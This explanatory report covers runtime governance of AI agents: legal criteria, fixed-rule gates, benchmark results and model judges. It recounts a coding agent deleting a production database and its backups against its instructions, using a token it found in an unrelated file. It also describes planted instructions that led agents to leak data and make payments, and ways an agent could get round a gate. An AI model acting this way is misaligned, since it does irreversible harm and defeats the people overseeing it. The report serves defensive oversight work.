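# Checking AI agents' actions against governance criteria such as oversight and transparency

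## Governance criteria and the actions of AI agents

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions with tools. A person gives it a goal in ordinary language, such as fixing a failing payment test, and the agent works out the steps, runs them and adjusts to the results. Agents now merge code, change databases and send messages for companies and public bodies. Those organisations have to answer for what their software does, under laws, standards and policies that call for human oversight, transparency, accountability, privacy and fairness. Such a requirement is a governance criterion when someone uses it to judge an action.

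The practical aim is to judge an agent's action before it takes effect. Organisations try to do this with fixed rules, language models acting as judges, or approvals and evidence from outside the agent, or by first identifying which criteria can be checked on a single action. All these approaches start from texts whose drafters were mostly not thinking about single actions.

### Agents, actions and gates

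There is no single agreed definition of an agent. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), makes a useful distinction for judging agents' actions. An agent's action-space is the range of actions it can take, which depends on the tools it may use and its permissions on them. Its autonomy is how far it decides for itself how to reach a goal, which depends on its instructions and on how much humans take part. The two can vary independently. For example, an agent that can deploy software but needs human approval at each step has a large action-space and little autonomy. An agent that can read every file but not write to any has a small action-space, even if nobody watches it.

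A proposed action is a step the agent intends to take, such as a tool call, a merge or a deployment. The execution path is the ordered series of steps the agent has already taken on the task, and the trace is the stored record of that path, including inputs, outputs and decisions. The path matters because the same proposed action can be harmless or alarming depending on what came before it. For example, uploading a file to an outside server may be harmless after the agent has read public documentation but alarming after it has opened the customer table.

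A gate is a point in the software that an action must pass before it takes effect. One or more checks run at the gate, and each returns a verdict or score for one criterion on one action. An instruction, such as telling an agent never to touch the live database, is much weaker than a gate because it leaves the decision to the agent. Withholding the database password removes that choice. IMDA advises organisations to prefer hard limits of this kind, and to add monitoring or human review where they have to rely on softer ones, such as instructions.

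### From pull request to deployment

Software teams had checkpoints for code changes long before they had AI agents. A programmer or agent works on a separate copy of the code, then opens a pull request, which proposes a change to the code repository without changing anything for customers. The pull request shows every added and deleted line, along with a written summary.

Automated tests run next. They run the new code and compare its results with the expected ones. Scanners often run alongside them to look for known security flaws or passwords left in the files. A reviewer reads the change, asks for corrections and approves it. Most code-hosting services let a team block the merge until the tests pass and a set number of people have approved. Merging writes the change into the main version of the code, and deployment puts that version on the machines that serve customers. Some teams deploy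 automatically after every merge, so the checks before the merge are the last ones before the change reaches customers.

The steps differ in how easily a team can undo them. A merge is easy to reverse because the repository keeps every earlier version. A deployment is harder to undo once the new code has altered a database or sent something to another company, because putting the old code back does not undo either. Passing tests show only that the code does what their author thought to check, and few people write a test that fails when personal data goes to the wrong place.

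In a hypothetical case, an engineer at a consumer-lending company in the EU asks a coding agent to tidy up the loan-application service and make its errors easier to diagnose. The agent searches the code, edits several files, runs the tests and opens a pull request, which it proposes to merge and deploy. The change drops an old column from the customer database because no code in the repository reads it any more. It also changes the error handling to send details of each failure, including the customer's email address, to a log service run by an outside firm. All the tests pass. The agent's summary reads "remove unused column, improve error logging", which is accurate but incomplete.

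Somebody, or something, now has to decide whether this change may go through, and against what.

### The articles of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, states the criteria in the most detail. It puts duties on providers, who develop an AI system or have it developed and supply it under their own name, and on deployers, who use a system under their authority. A company that builds an agent for its own staff can be both. The heaviest duties concern "high-risk" systems, a legal category that depends on what a system is for.

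According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, high-risk systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime. The relevant events are those that help people spot risks or substantial modifications of the system, and those that the provider and deployer need for monitoring. Legislators listed specific log fields only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance, and not for other uses such as coding agents. Logs for remote biometric identification must contain the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

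Article 13 requires transparency toward deployers, a narrower audience than the word "transparency" suggests. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, deployers must be able to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Most of the article concerns the instructions for use, in which the provider must state the system's intended purpose, its tested accuracy, the known circumstances that create risks, the oversight measures and, where relevant, how to collect and read the logs. A provider can write much of this before the system has taken any action.

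Human oversight gets the fullest treatment. Under the wording on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, people must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use, with measures in proportion to its risks, autonomy and context. The provider must supply the system in such a way that the people with the oversight role can, as appropriate and proportionate:

- understand its capacities and limitations and monitor it, so as to detect anomalies and malfunctions
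- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or similar procedure.

That list does not include approval in advance. A company that makes an engineer click "approve" on every pull request may still lack several things on the list.

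The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out deployers' duties. They must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority", and monitor the system in operation. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed presents a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. They must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise. They must also tell people when a high-risk system of the listed kinds makes or assists decisions about them. A lender or other financial institution that already follows EU financial-services rules on internal governance counts as having met the general monitoring duty.

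Article 50 applies whether or not a system is high-risk. Of its four disclosure duties, the most important for agents is that people must know when they are dealing with an AI system. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), an agent that can interact with people must disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it acts. The Commission also says the agent should identify itself to the person instructing it at key steps, such as the point of authorisation.

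In its guidelines, the Commission names coding agents among the systems within scope, but it exempts code assistants and code-review chatbots that are available only to professional developers, because nobody in that setting expects a human on the other end. It is unclear which treatment applies to an agent that opens pull requests. If every reviewer is a developer who knows that the account belongs to a machine, the exemption probably covers the agent. If the requests arrive under an engineer's name, or go to a compliance officer for signature, the exemption is harder to invoke, because the Commission reserves it for cases where almost no doubt remains. The guidelines are non-binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

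Article 50 also requires providers to mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable way. This duty has little bearing on a pull request because, according to the law firm William Fry, the Commission's guidelines exclude source code from it.

### What binds in December 2026

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, and a grace period for marking the output of older generative systems ended on 2 December. The duties for high-risk systems in listed uses, such as hiring and credit, were also due to apply from 2 August 2026, but legislators postponed them a few days before. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), Articles 12, 13, 14 and 26 will apply to these stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027, and to high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028. High-risk systems already on the market by the relevant date are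 generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

The main reason for the delay is that the harmonised standards the Act relies on were late. These are technical specifications from the European standards bodies, and a provider who follows them is legally presumed to comply. The European Parliament and Council cite the delayed availability of both the standards and national authorities as grounds for the new dates. The law firm Cooley describes the sixteen extra months for stand-alone systems as time to finish the standards and build compliance programmes around them. The Commission also has to issue guidelines on the high-risk requirements. In the summer of 2026, a company writing compliance checks had the wording of the articles but no harmonised standard to explain what adequate logging or effective oversight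 meant in engineering terms.

Many agents will remain outside these articles even after 2027, because the Act classifies systems by their use, not by whether they are agents. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives credit scoring that can deny someone a loan as an example of a high-risk use. IAPP, the association of privacy professionals, advises smaller firms that classification depends on a system's intended purpose, function, context and actual deployment. At the lending company, the model that scores applicants would therefore be high-risk, but on the face of it the coding agent that maintains the application service would not. An agent that edits the scoring model is a harder case. The duties would still apply to the scoring system, but the agent's edit might be a substantial modification of the kind that the Article 12 logs should help to reveal.

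The company therefore borrows most of its criteria for the coding agent. It may adopt Articles 12 to 14 of the AI Act as internal policy, because customers expect it or because the scoring model will need the same controls in a year. A merge that falls short of those articles would then violate company policy but, for now, not the Act itself.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), by contrast, already applies, and the July amendments do not change it. Its principle of data minimisation requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose of the processing. The GDPR defines processing to include even a single operation on personal data, so it covers sending one customer's email address to the log service.

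### The voluntary frameworks

Corporate policies on AI often refer to three further texts. The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, is voluntary guidance on four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. It also describes characteristics of trustworthy AI, including accountability and transparency, privacy, and the management of harmful bias. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from the same year, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, risk assessments, audits and reviews through which an organisation runs its use of AI. Auditors can certify an organisation against the standard, but the certificate covers the management system and does not assess individual deployments. The agentic AI profile from the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley,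 adapts the NIST functions to agents.

Singapore's framework deals most directly with agents' actions. After more than 60 companies commented on the first version, version 1.5 came out in May 2026 and was updated in June. IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of everything agents do becomes impractical at scale, and recommends checkpoints where a human must approve an action. It suggests requiring approval for high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data; irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending communications or making payments; behaviour unusual for the agent; and anything else the user has chosen to reserve for human approval. Approval requests should be short and make the risk clear.

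Both parts of the lending company's pull request would meet these triggers or come close. Dropping the column permanently deletes data, at least if no backup survives. The new logging almost exactly matches one of the framework's risk factors, an agent whose access to outside systems lets data leak to third parties. But a checkpoint that monitors only the agent's own messages would miss this, because the agent doesn't send customer data itself. It writes code that will send the data after deployment, each time a customer hits an error.

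In one of the framework's case studies, Dayos, an enterprise-software company, replaced its IT helpdesk system with an agent and scored every type of ticket on three questions: how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a human could realistically review each step. About 60% of tickets, such as password resets, went to the agent alone, with a reviewer auditing a sample every two weeks. Another 30% required an engineer's approval before anything ran. Dayos barred the agent from the remaining 10%, which included production deployments, security changes and permission changes.

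Under that policy, nobody would have to judge the lending company's deployment, because the agent could not propose it. This is the right answer for some companies, but it gives up the benefit for which others adopt coding agents. The policy also sorts actions by type, so it would treat a one-word correction to a help page the same as the removal of a database column if both counted as production deployments.

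### What one action must satisfy

All these texts set requirements mainly for organisations and systems. They require providers to design and document, deployers to assign and monitor, and managers to assess and review. A gate has to approve or reject a single change, often within minutes, and the texts give almost no guidance on that decision. IMDA acknowledges the problem when it writes that familiar principles such as transparency and fairness "need to be translated in practice for agents".

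The clearest exception is in Article 14 itself. For remote biometric identification, a deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, except in some police and border uses. This rule sets a specific condition on a single action, and Article 12 requires that the system be able to log who verified the match. A programmer could use these two provisions to write a check that blocks the action until the condition is met. The Commission's guidance that agents identify themselves at the point of authorisation is nearly as concrete. Legislators wrote no comparable rule for merging code or altering a database.

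When a governance criterion doesn't apply directly to single actions, a compliance officer and an engineer usually have to translate it into one that does. For example, the requirement that people can effectively oversee a system while it is in use describes an arrangement over months, so it can't be checked on a single code merge. The company can replace it with a question about the merge, such as whether someone with the power to refuse the change saw it beforehand. This substitute is reasonable, but it is the company's own interpretation, and another company would choose differently.

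The replacement check can also be too lenient or too strict compared with the original criterion. Every merge in a year might pass even though the reviewers lacked the training that Article 26 requires. Or a merge might fail because the reviewer was ill and a colleague approved it, in a company whose oversight is otherwise excellent. Passing the check is therefore evidence of compliance, and the strength of that evidence depends on how well the check translates the criterion.

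For the lending company's pull request, the criteria translate into questions like these.

| Criterion | Main texts behind it | Questions about the pull request |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26; IMDA | Has someone with the competence and authority to refuse looked at both changes? Did that person understand that one deletes data and the other sends data out? Can anyone halt the deployment, and restore the column afterwards? |
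| Transparency | AI Act, Article 13 | Can a reviewer tell from the summary and the code what will happen once the change is live, including where the email addresses go? |
| Disclosure | AI Act, Article 50 | Does the reviewer know that an agent wrote the change, and for whom it was acting? |
| Accountability | AI Act, Articles 12 and 26; ISO/IEC 42001 | Will the trace let someone work out later which request led to the change and what the agent did on the way? Which person answers for the result? |
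| Privacy | GDPR | Does anyone need an email address to diagnose these errors? Does the company have a contract with the log firm that covers this data? Must the company keep the data in the old column, or should it have deleted the data already? |
| Fairness | NIST framework; IMDA | Do staff outside the engineering team still use the old column to check past lending decisions for bias? |

Checking some of these criteria requires judging what a person understands, or knowing a fact that nobody has recorded in the repository. A few can be checked from the text of the change alone. For example, before the merge, a short program can look for new code that drops a column or passes a field called "email" to an address outside the company.

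## Writing criteria as rules that run before an action

A program that searches a pull request for a dropped database column is a fixed rule. Its author decides in advance which facts count and what verdict follows from them. The same input always gives the same verdict, so an auditor with the stored input and the right version of the rule can reproduce the verdict a year later. Because the rule runs at a gate before the action, it does not depend on the agent obeying its prompt.

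### An instruction that did not hold

In April 2026 Cursor, a coding agent running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car-rental businesses. Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, reports that the agent was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, where developers try out changes, when it ran into a credential mismatch. Its instructions ruled out destructive or irreversible commands unless a user explicitly asked for them. It deleted the database and the backups anyway, in nine seconds. Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds*, reports that it did not ask for confirmation first. Rental businesses lost access to bookings and customer records during an outage of more than 30 hours. Two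 days after the deletion the founder, Jer Crane, confirmed that the company had its data back.

Most of these details come from Crane himself, and online commentators tended to blame him rather than the agent, as Baba Aissa reported in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* (2026). When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the safety rules it had broken. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* cautions that such a reply does not show understanding, and it is poor evidence of why the agent acted. But it does suggest, whoever was to blame, that the model had received the rules and that having them in the prompt was not enough to prevent the deletion. A gate that refuses to delete a production database without a recorded approval would have blocked any unapproved deletion, however the model treated its instructions.

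### A rule as a function of the path

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, give a general account of such rules. They treat each one as a function, written π, with four inputs:

- the agent, with its registered purpose, owner, risk class and tools
- the execution path so far
- the proposed action, which has a type and an input but no output yet, because it has not run
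- the shared state, which holds facts about all the organisation's agents, such as which of them have read which kinds of data.

Before each action, the software computes the output, a number between 0 and 1 that the paper defines as the probability that the action would violate the rule. It does not have to reread the whole path, because a few running values are usually enough: the highest sensitivity of any data read, whether an approval has occurred, and the number of steps.

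Ordinary access control is a special case of this function. It looks up the agent and the type of action in a list, and returns 0 if the list allows the combination and 1 if not. It ignores the path, the content of the action and the shared state. An agent with permission to read the customer table and to send email therefore passes both lookups, even when it is about to email the table to a stranger.

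A prompt is not a case of the function at all, because it produces no verdict on a proposed action. It only makes some actions less likely. (The paper's abstract does list prompts as a special case, but its formal section is more careful.)

Kaptein and colleagues give eight example rules, five of which need the path.

| Rule | When it signals a violation | Needs the path? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent integrity | The agent's definition has changed since registration | No |
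| Documentation | The agent lacks a recorded purpose, risk class or owner | No |
| Time restriction | The agent is running outside its permitted hours | No |
| Personal-data check | The action would access personal data, and no step that checks for such data has come before it | Yes |
| Approval | A high-risk agent proposes an external action, and no human approval has come before it | Yes |
| Data exfiltration | The action sends data outside; the score rises with the sensitivity of the data accessed earlier | Yes |
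| Information barrier | The agent has seen data from one side of a barrier, and the action involves the other side | Yes |
| Execution bounds | The score rises with the number of steps and reaches 1 at a set maximum | Yes |

The first three rules can run once, before the task starts. The time restriction also needs a clock, which is not among the four inputs, so an auditor must know when the rule ran to reproduce its result. Only the information barrier uses all four inputs. It covers cases such as a bank's advisory agent asking a trading agent for help after seeing a pending deal.

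Kaptein and Khan work for Kyvvu, a company developing a platform of this kind, and the paper reports no experiment. It also gives the AI Act's old date of August 2026 for the high-risk duties. Its points about access control and prompts follow from the definitions, so they do not depend on any of that. Other evidence is needed to show whether rules of this kind work well in practice.

### Combining several rules into one score

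A gate usually runs several rules on each action but must return one decision. Kaptein and colleagues combine the rules' outputs with the formula v = 1 − ∏(1 − π), where ∏ means multiplying the terms for all the rules. If π is the probability that the action violates a given rule, 1 − π is the probability that it does not. The product is the probability that the action violates none of the rules, and v is the probability that it violates at least one.

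Suppose the lending company runs three rules on the agent's proposed deployment. A data rule scores the most sensitive data that the new code will send outside the company. Here that is customer contact details, which are at level 3 of 5 on the company's scale, so the rule returns 0.6. A step-count rule returns 0.2, because the agent has taken 40 of a permitted 200 steps. Together these give v = 1 − (0.4 × 0.8) = 0.68. An approval rule then returns 1, because there is no human approval on the path. Its term in the product is 0, so v is 1 whatever the other rules return. The company sets thresholds on v, above which the software blocks the action or pauses it and asks a person.

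Multiplying is valid only if the violations are independent, meaning that one makes another neither more nor less likely. This assumption, which the paper never states, will often fail, since a longer run gives an agent more chances to touch sensitive data. With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, the true chance of at least one violation could be as low as 0.6, if the rarer violation only occurs alongside the other, or as high as 0.8, if the two never occur together. The possible error grows with the number of rules. Ten rules that each return 0.1 give a combined score of 0.65, even if all ten restate the same concern and the true chance is 0.1. Kaptein and colleagues do recognise that many low scores can together block an action that no single rule would block, and they advise companies to run new rules at first in a mode that only logs the verdicts.

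The scores that go into the formula are a bigger problem. If they were calibrated, about 60% of the actions that score 0.6 would turn out to be violations. The data rule's 0.6 means only that contact details sit three-fifths of the way up a scale the company drew up itself. If the company added a sixth level for medical records, the same deployment's data score would fall to 0.5 and v would fall from 0.68 to 0.60, although the risk was the same. A threshold of 0.65 would block the deployment before the change and allow it afterwards. The step-count score is even further from a probability, because an agent that has used 40 of its 200 steps has not violated the limit. The paper acknowledges that Kyvvu's own software treats scores as indicators of severity. Calibrating them would require a large collection of traces in which people had marked the real violations, and none large enough exists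 yet.

According to the paper, most rules that organisations need have only two possible outputs. If every rule returns 0 or 1, the formula simply blocks the action when any rule fires, and both problems disappear. The approval rule already works this way. A company can use fixed rules as vetoes now, without treating 0.68 as a probability.

### From a written policy to running code

Someone still has to turn the written policy into rules. Three research groups have done this and tested their rules, mainly on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers under an airline's or shop's written policy.

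The most direct method is to write the rules by hand. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, wrote four small checks for the airline. Each reads the agent's proposed call and the current database, then allows or rejects the call. The checks cover whether a booking is eligible for cancellation, whether baggage charges are right, whether the agent is changing the number of passengers, and whether it has read a record before writing to it. A rejected call never runs, and the agent receives the reason so it can try something else.

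A language model can draft rules much faster than an engineer can write them by hand. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, tested how far such drafts can be trusted. Their compiler, also called NOMOS, first splits the policy into clauses. A language model then proposes rules for each clause, choosing conditions from a fixed list that a person has prepared. An ordinary program checks each rule against the list of tools and the inputs each tool accepts, and repairs or rejects the faulty ones. The model drafts the rules five times, and the gate uses only those that a majority of the drafts agree on, each with its original clause attached. The gate then produces its verdicts without a language model.

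Many of the drafts were unusable. For example, the shop's policy requires the agent to authenticate the customer at the start. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two lookup tools that perform the authentication, so no conversation could start. The program found structural faults like this in 29 of 79 draft rules for the airline and 7 of 53 for the shop. In a separate run with the checks switched off, 8 of the 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 shop rules could not work. A frontier model made some of the same kinds of errors, so drafts from a better model still need checking.

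Other mistranslations produce rules that run but forbid the wrong thing. In a third domain, telecoms, the policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The draft rule forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time they make sense. Yu and colleagues caught the error by replaying the rule over recorded conversations, where it would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs. Any company with stored traces could run the same test before enabling a rule.

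Subtler errors got through. The airline's policy bars changes to the flights on a basic-economy ticket but allows customers to upgrade the cabin. The compiled rule blocked both, and so did the hand-written rules used as an independent reference, so comparing the two rule sets could not reveal the mistake. The researchers found it only when they had a language model review individual refusals and then checked its objections against the transcripts.

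The third system, FORGE, can express more complicated rules. Its policies use Datalog, a logic language in which a program consists of facts and rules for deriving further facts (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, 2026). FORGE records every message, tool call and result in a graph that shows which events may have influenced which others. Before an action runs, FORGE derives everything that follows from the graph and the rules, and blocks the action if the results include a denial. Rules can therefore cover indirect influence. For example, a rule can block an email if its content may depend on both a secret file and an untrusted document, however many steps ago the agent read them.

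One of their case studies is a gate on GitHub's Copilot Chat, a coding agent. The central rule, `Deny(a) :- IsPush(a), UncoveredBySast(_)`, denies action a if it pushes code to the shared repository and any recent edit has not passed a static-analysis scan, an automated search of the code for known kinds of flaw. A scan counts for an edit only if it came after the edit, so the agent cannot satisfy the rule by scanning first and changing the code later. In the demonstration, the agent adds a search feature that would let an attacker send commands to the database. The unit tests pass, and the agent tries to push. The gate blocks the push and returns an instruction to run the scan, which finds the flaw. The agent then rewrites the query, passes the scans and pushes successfully.

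FORGE also uses a language model to translate written policies into Datalog. It checks that each relevant requirement has at least one rule and that each rule has a basis in the text, but says that the translation carries no formal guarantee. Small differences in a rule's wording can greatly change what one approval permits. In FORGE's airline policy, a customer's confirmation counts wherever it occurs in the conversation and whichever reservation it concerns. Kaptein and colleagues' approval rule likewise accepts any earlier approval on the path. Under either rule, if an engineer at the lending company approved a correction to a comment, that approval would also permit the removal of the column later in the same task. In NOMOS, each confirmation expires when the action it covers goes ahead, so the next change needs a new one.

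### Results on the benchmark

The three groups used different agents and counted violations differently, so the rows below can be used to compare each gate with its own baseline but not to rank the gates.

| Test | Agent's model | What the gate stopped | Tasks completed, without and with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddy and colleagues, airline | GPT-4o mini | 132 calls in 250 runs | 29.6% → 42.0% |
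| Yu and colleagues, airline | Gemma 4 26B | 226 calls in 250 runs; violations fell from 66.3% to 2.6% of executed changes | 39.2% → 47.6% |
| Yu and colleagues, shop | Gemma 4 26B | 208 calls in 456 runs; violations fell from 30.8% to 6.9% of executed changes | 52.4% → 50.2% |
| Palumbo and colleagues, airline | Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro | At least one call in 33 of 150 pairings of task and model | 74.7% → 81.5% |
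| Palumbo and colleagues, shop | The same three | At least one call in 72 of 342 pairings | 86.3% → 87.4% |

Blocking an agent's forbidden actions can help it finish its work, because the benchmark scores the final state of the database and the airline's tools carry out forbidden changes without returning an error. In Reddy and colleagues' test, 78% of the failures had a wrong final state and no error message. If a forbidden cancellation is blocked, the run can still succeed. The gain held up when they repeated the test with 15 new runs per task. It did not appear in a small test on the shop's tools, which already refuse many forbidden calls. Success there went from 62.5% to 57.8%, a difference that could be chance. NOMOS's gain on the airline is also within the range of chance for a single attempt, though the gated agent was significantly more likely to succeed two, three or four times in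 a row.

The fall in violations is better evidence for a compliance officer than the rise in completed tasks, but it depends on how you read the policy. The 66.3% figure includes every change that lacked its own confirmation. If one "yes" may cover a batch of announced changes, the airline figure falls from 36.8% to 2.6% and the shop figure from 13.6% to 5.3%. The airline agent also made only about a third as many changes under the gate. The counts cover only the 16 airline clauses and 11 shop clauses that the researchers' checker encodes.

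Gates help stronger agents less. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best airline score without FORGE, but its score fell from 82.5% to 81.0% with it, while GPT-5.2's rose from 63.0% to 77.5%. None of the tests includes the strongest models of late 2026, which may attempt fewer forbidden actions. GPT-5.2 still triggered Reddy and colleagues' gates in 43 of 250 runs, so the problem was not limited to small models.

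Palumbo and colleagues also ran tests outside customer service. An agent prompted not to leak data sent secret merger plans to an attacker in all five trials, after reading a document with planted instructions. With FORGE, it leaked nothing and still completed the legitimate task every time. A drug-safety system with several agents made 40 unapproved queries to a US Food and Drug Administration database in 15 trials without FORGE. FORGE stopped all such queries with no loss of accuracy.

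Checking fixed rules adds little delay. A NOMOS decision takes about 3 microseconds, and FORGE's median decision time is under a millisecond. Reddy and colleagues give no timing, but their checks only read a database and don't call a model. Most of the delay comes from what the agent does after a refusal. The drug-safety runs took 67 seconds on average, up from 59, as agents went back for the approval they had skipped. By comparison, a model judge that Yu and colleagues built for the same airline tasks added 74% to the running time.

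### Wrongful blocks

Reddy and colleagues audited their gates by comparing each refusal with the benchmark's correct solution. The cancellation gate refused 161 calls, all correctly, while the baggage gate refused 42 and was right about only two. Both were short, deterministic checks that the same people wrote from the same policy. A deterministic rule gives the same answer each time, even when that answer is wrong. Almost all of the overall gain came from the cancellation gate, so a company that looked only at the total would have kept the baggage gate too.

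A refusal can also leave the agent stuck. In one of the airline tasks, the gate repeatedly blocked the agent, which found no permitted solution in any of its five attempts.

Rules about where an instruction came from reduce the completion of legitimate tasks the most. The AgentDojo benchmark gives agents office and banking tasks in which some of the material they read contains instructions planted to redirect them. A natural defence is a rule that the agent may only send things to, or change, targets that the user has named. On AgentDojo's Slack tasks, NOMOS's version of this rule cut successful attacks from 70.5% to zero, but it also cut the completion of legitimate tasks, with no attack present, from 90.5% to 14.3%. On the travel tasks, completion fell by only 5 percentage points, mainly because legitimate travel tasks less often involve targets that the agent has to discover by reading.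 FORGE's more selective rules cut successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.9% across all the tasks, but legitimate completion still fell from 83.7% to 62.5%.

A coding agent finds most of the files it edits by reading the repository, so applying this kind of rule to every edit would probably work badly. The rule is easier to justify for the few actions that send something outside the company.

### Ways around the gate

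Palumbo and colleagues can guarantee that no action forbidden by the policy runs, but only if every relevant action passes through the gate before it takes effect and the rules receive correct facts.

The PocketOS agent shows how the first condition can fail. Ticong (2026) reports in *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’* that the agent had found in an unrelated file an API token, a credential for giving commands to the hosting service. A gate on the agent's listed tools might never have received the deletion command. FORGE covers the tool calls of several agent frameworks and two common Python libraries for web requests, but it doesn't cover an agent that opens a raw network connection. The Copilot rule checks for the words "git push" in the command, so it could well miss a script that pushes under another name. Kaptein and colleagues concede that an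 agent that can run code can in principle write code that avoids the gate, and that only limits on its environment can prevent this.

A gate is therefore often best placed in the system it protects. For example, a code-hosting service can block merges until tests pass. Because the service enforces this rule on its own servers, a script on the agent's machine can't change it unless the agent has an administrator's credentials. Similarly, PocketOS's hosting service could have required a second confirmation before deleting a live volume, no matter who held the token.

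Gates can also crash. Reddy and colleagues let the action proceed when a check fails to run, so that a bug doesn't block good work. Kaptein and colleagues consider blocking the only acceptable default where a regulator expects the guarantee. Blocking is clearly right when the lending company's deployment would delete data, since a delay does much less harm than losing the data.

### Facts the gate does not have

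The second condition is harder to meet because some facts are not available to the gate. Reddy and colleagues limit their method to rules that can be checked against the proposed call and the current database. Such rules can do better than the agent. In one airline task, the customer lies about the booking to get a cancellation. Agents without the gate almost always gave in, while those with it succeeded in all 16 runs, because the gate checks the booking record rather than the customer's claims. NOMOS likewise never accepts the agent's own claim that a user has approved something.

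A rule often has to use a rough stand-in for the fact that matters. NOMOS's banking rules treat a payment as requested if the user has paid the recipient before. In 8 of 288 attacked runs, the agent followed a planted instruction and paid someone the user had paid before, and the payment passed every rule.

Several of the rules above would fail on the lending company's pull request. Kaptein and colleagues' exfiltration rule scores the data that the agent has accessed. This agent has read only source code and sends no customer data itself, so the rule returns 0. The company instead needs the data rule from the worked example, which checks what the new code will do. A simple version that searches for a field called "email" would miss the same address in a field called "contact", and would also block the code that sends customers their loan documents. A rule can establish that no code in the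 repository reads the old column, but not that nobody in the compliance department uses it in a spreadsheet for a yearly bias check.

FORGE lets a rule call a language model when no fixed test would work. In another case study, a manager's assistant asks someone's personal assistant when that person is free, and the reply mentions doctor's appointments. The rule uses a model to check whether the text gives reasons for being unavailable, blocks the reply if it does, and allows a second version that gives only the times. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that this check is probabilistic and that a single miss would be a breach of privacy.

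## Letting a model judge actions against written criteria

FORGE uses a language model for one awkward question, whether a calendar reply reveals why someone is busy. A company can go further and have a model judge actions against most of its policy. A model judge is a language model, or a classifier built from one, that reads an action and its context and decides whether the action meets a criterion written in ordinary language.

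The main argument for using a model as the judge is that a fixed rule can't take meaning into account, while a model can often work out from the surrounding code that a field called "contact" holds email addresses. Some evidence comes from privacy work, where *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (2026) found that off-the-shelf models matched or beat specialised compliance tools on nearly every task, though at a much higher cost.

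The number of criteria is also a problem. In *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance*, Pitis, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) estimated how many rules applied to MyCity, a New York City chatbot for small businesses that reporters caught giving illegal advice about evictions and tips. They had a language model list the relevant legal frameworks, which came to 141, and then count the provisions in a random sample of 30. The sample averaged about 15 provisions per framework, which implies roughly 2,100 in total. This is a model's count scaled up from a sample, so only the order of magnitude is meaningful. But few companies would want to code even a few hundred rules by hand and recode them whenever a law or an internal policy changed. With a model judge, a compliance officer can make those changes by editing the written criteria.

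Putting all those sentences in the agent's own prompt works less well. Pitis and colleagues cite a 2024 benchmark in which models followed over 90% of instructions when given one at a time, but under 60% when given six at once. Newer models probably do better, but a prompt still doesn't record which rules the agent followed.

Model judges already approve the actions of widely used coding agents. Anthropic keeps an internal log of cases in which its agents overstepped, such as by deleting remote branches or attempting changes to a production database. In its auto mode, a classifier approves the agent's actions, and Anthropic made this the default for most individual and team plans in August 2026 (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*). Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe a similar arrangement at OpenAI,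 where a second agent approves or denies any action that would cross the boundary of the first agent's restricted workspace. These judges assess danger and the user's intent. Before a model can judge an action against the AI Act or the GDPR, someone must also turn the law into questions that the model can answer.

### From a regulation to yes/no questions

Pitis and colleagues built a small verifier called the VFM, which takes a context, an agent's reply or action, and a list of questions. Each question must cover one property and be specific enough for a human auditor to answer from the trace alone, such as "Does the response cite the regulation it is applying?" Someone must first break up broader questions, such as whether the response complies with all the relevant securities rules. The researchers also exclude questions that are purely subjective, need outside knowledge, or concern outcomes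 that only appear over a long time.

Pitis and colleagues used language models to translate regulations into questions. For each of five regulations, Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposed about 50 questions, and Claude Opus 4.6 consolidated them into 9 to 14. Article 50 of the AI Act became nine questions. The verifier checks only those nine, so any duty they omit goes unchecked, however accurate the verdicts are. Pitis and colleagues have no general method for testing whether a set of questions covers its source, and leave that to future work.

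The VFM returns a verdict of yes, no or not applicable. The appendix uses the question "Does the response disclose that it is AI-generated?" to show why yes and no alone would not be enough.

| Situation | What the agent produces | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A person asks a chatbot to plan a trip | A greeting that identifies it as an AI, then three options | Yes |
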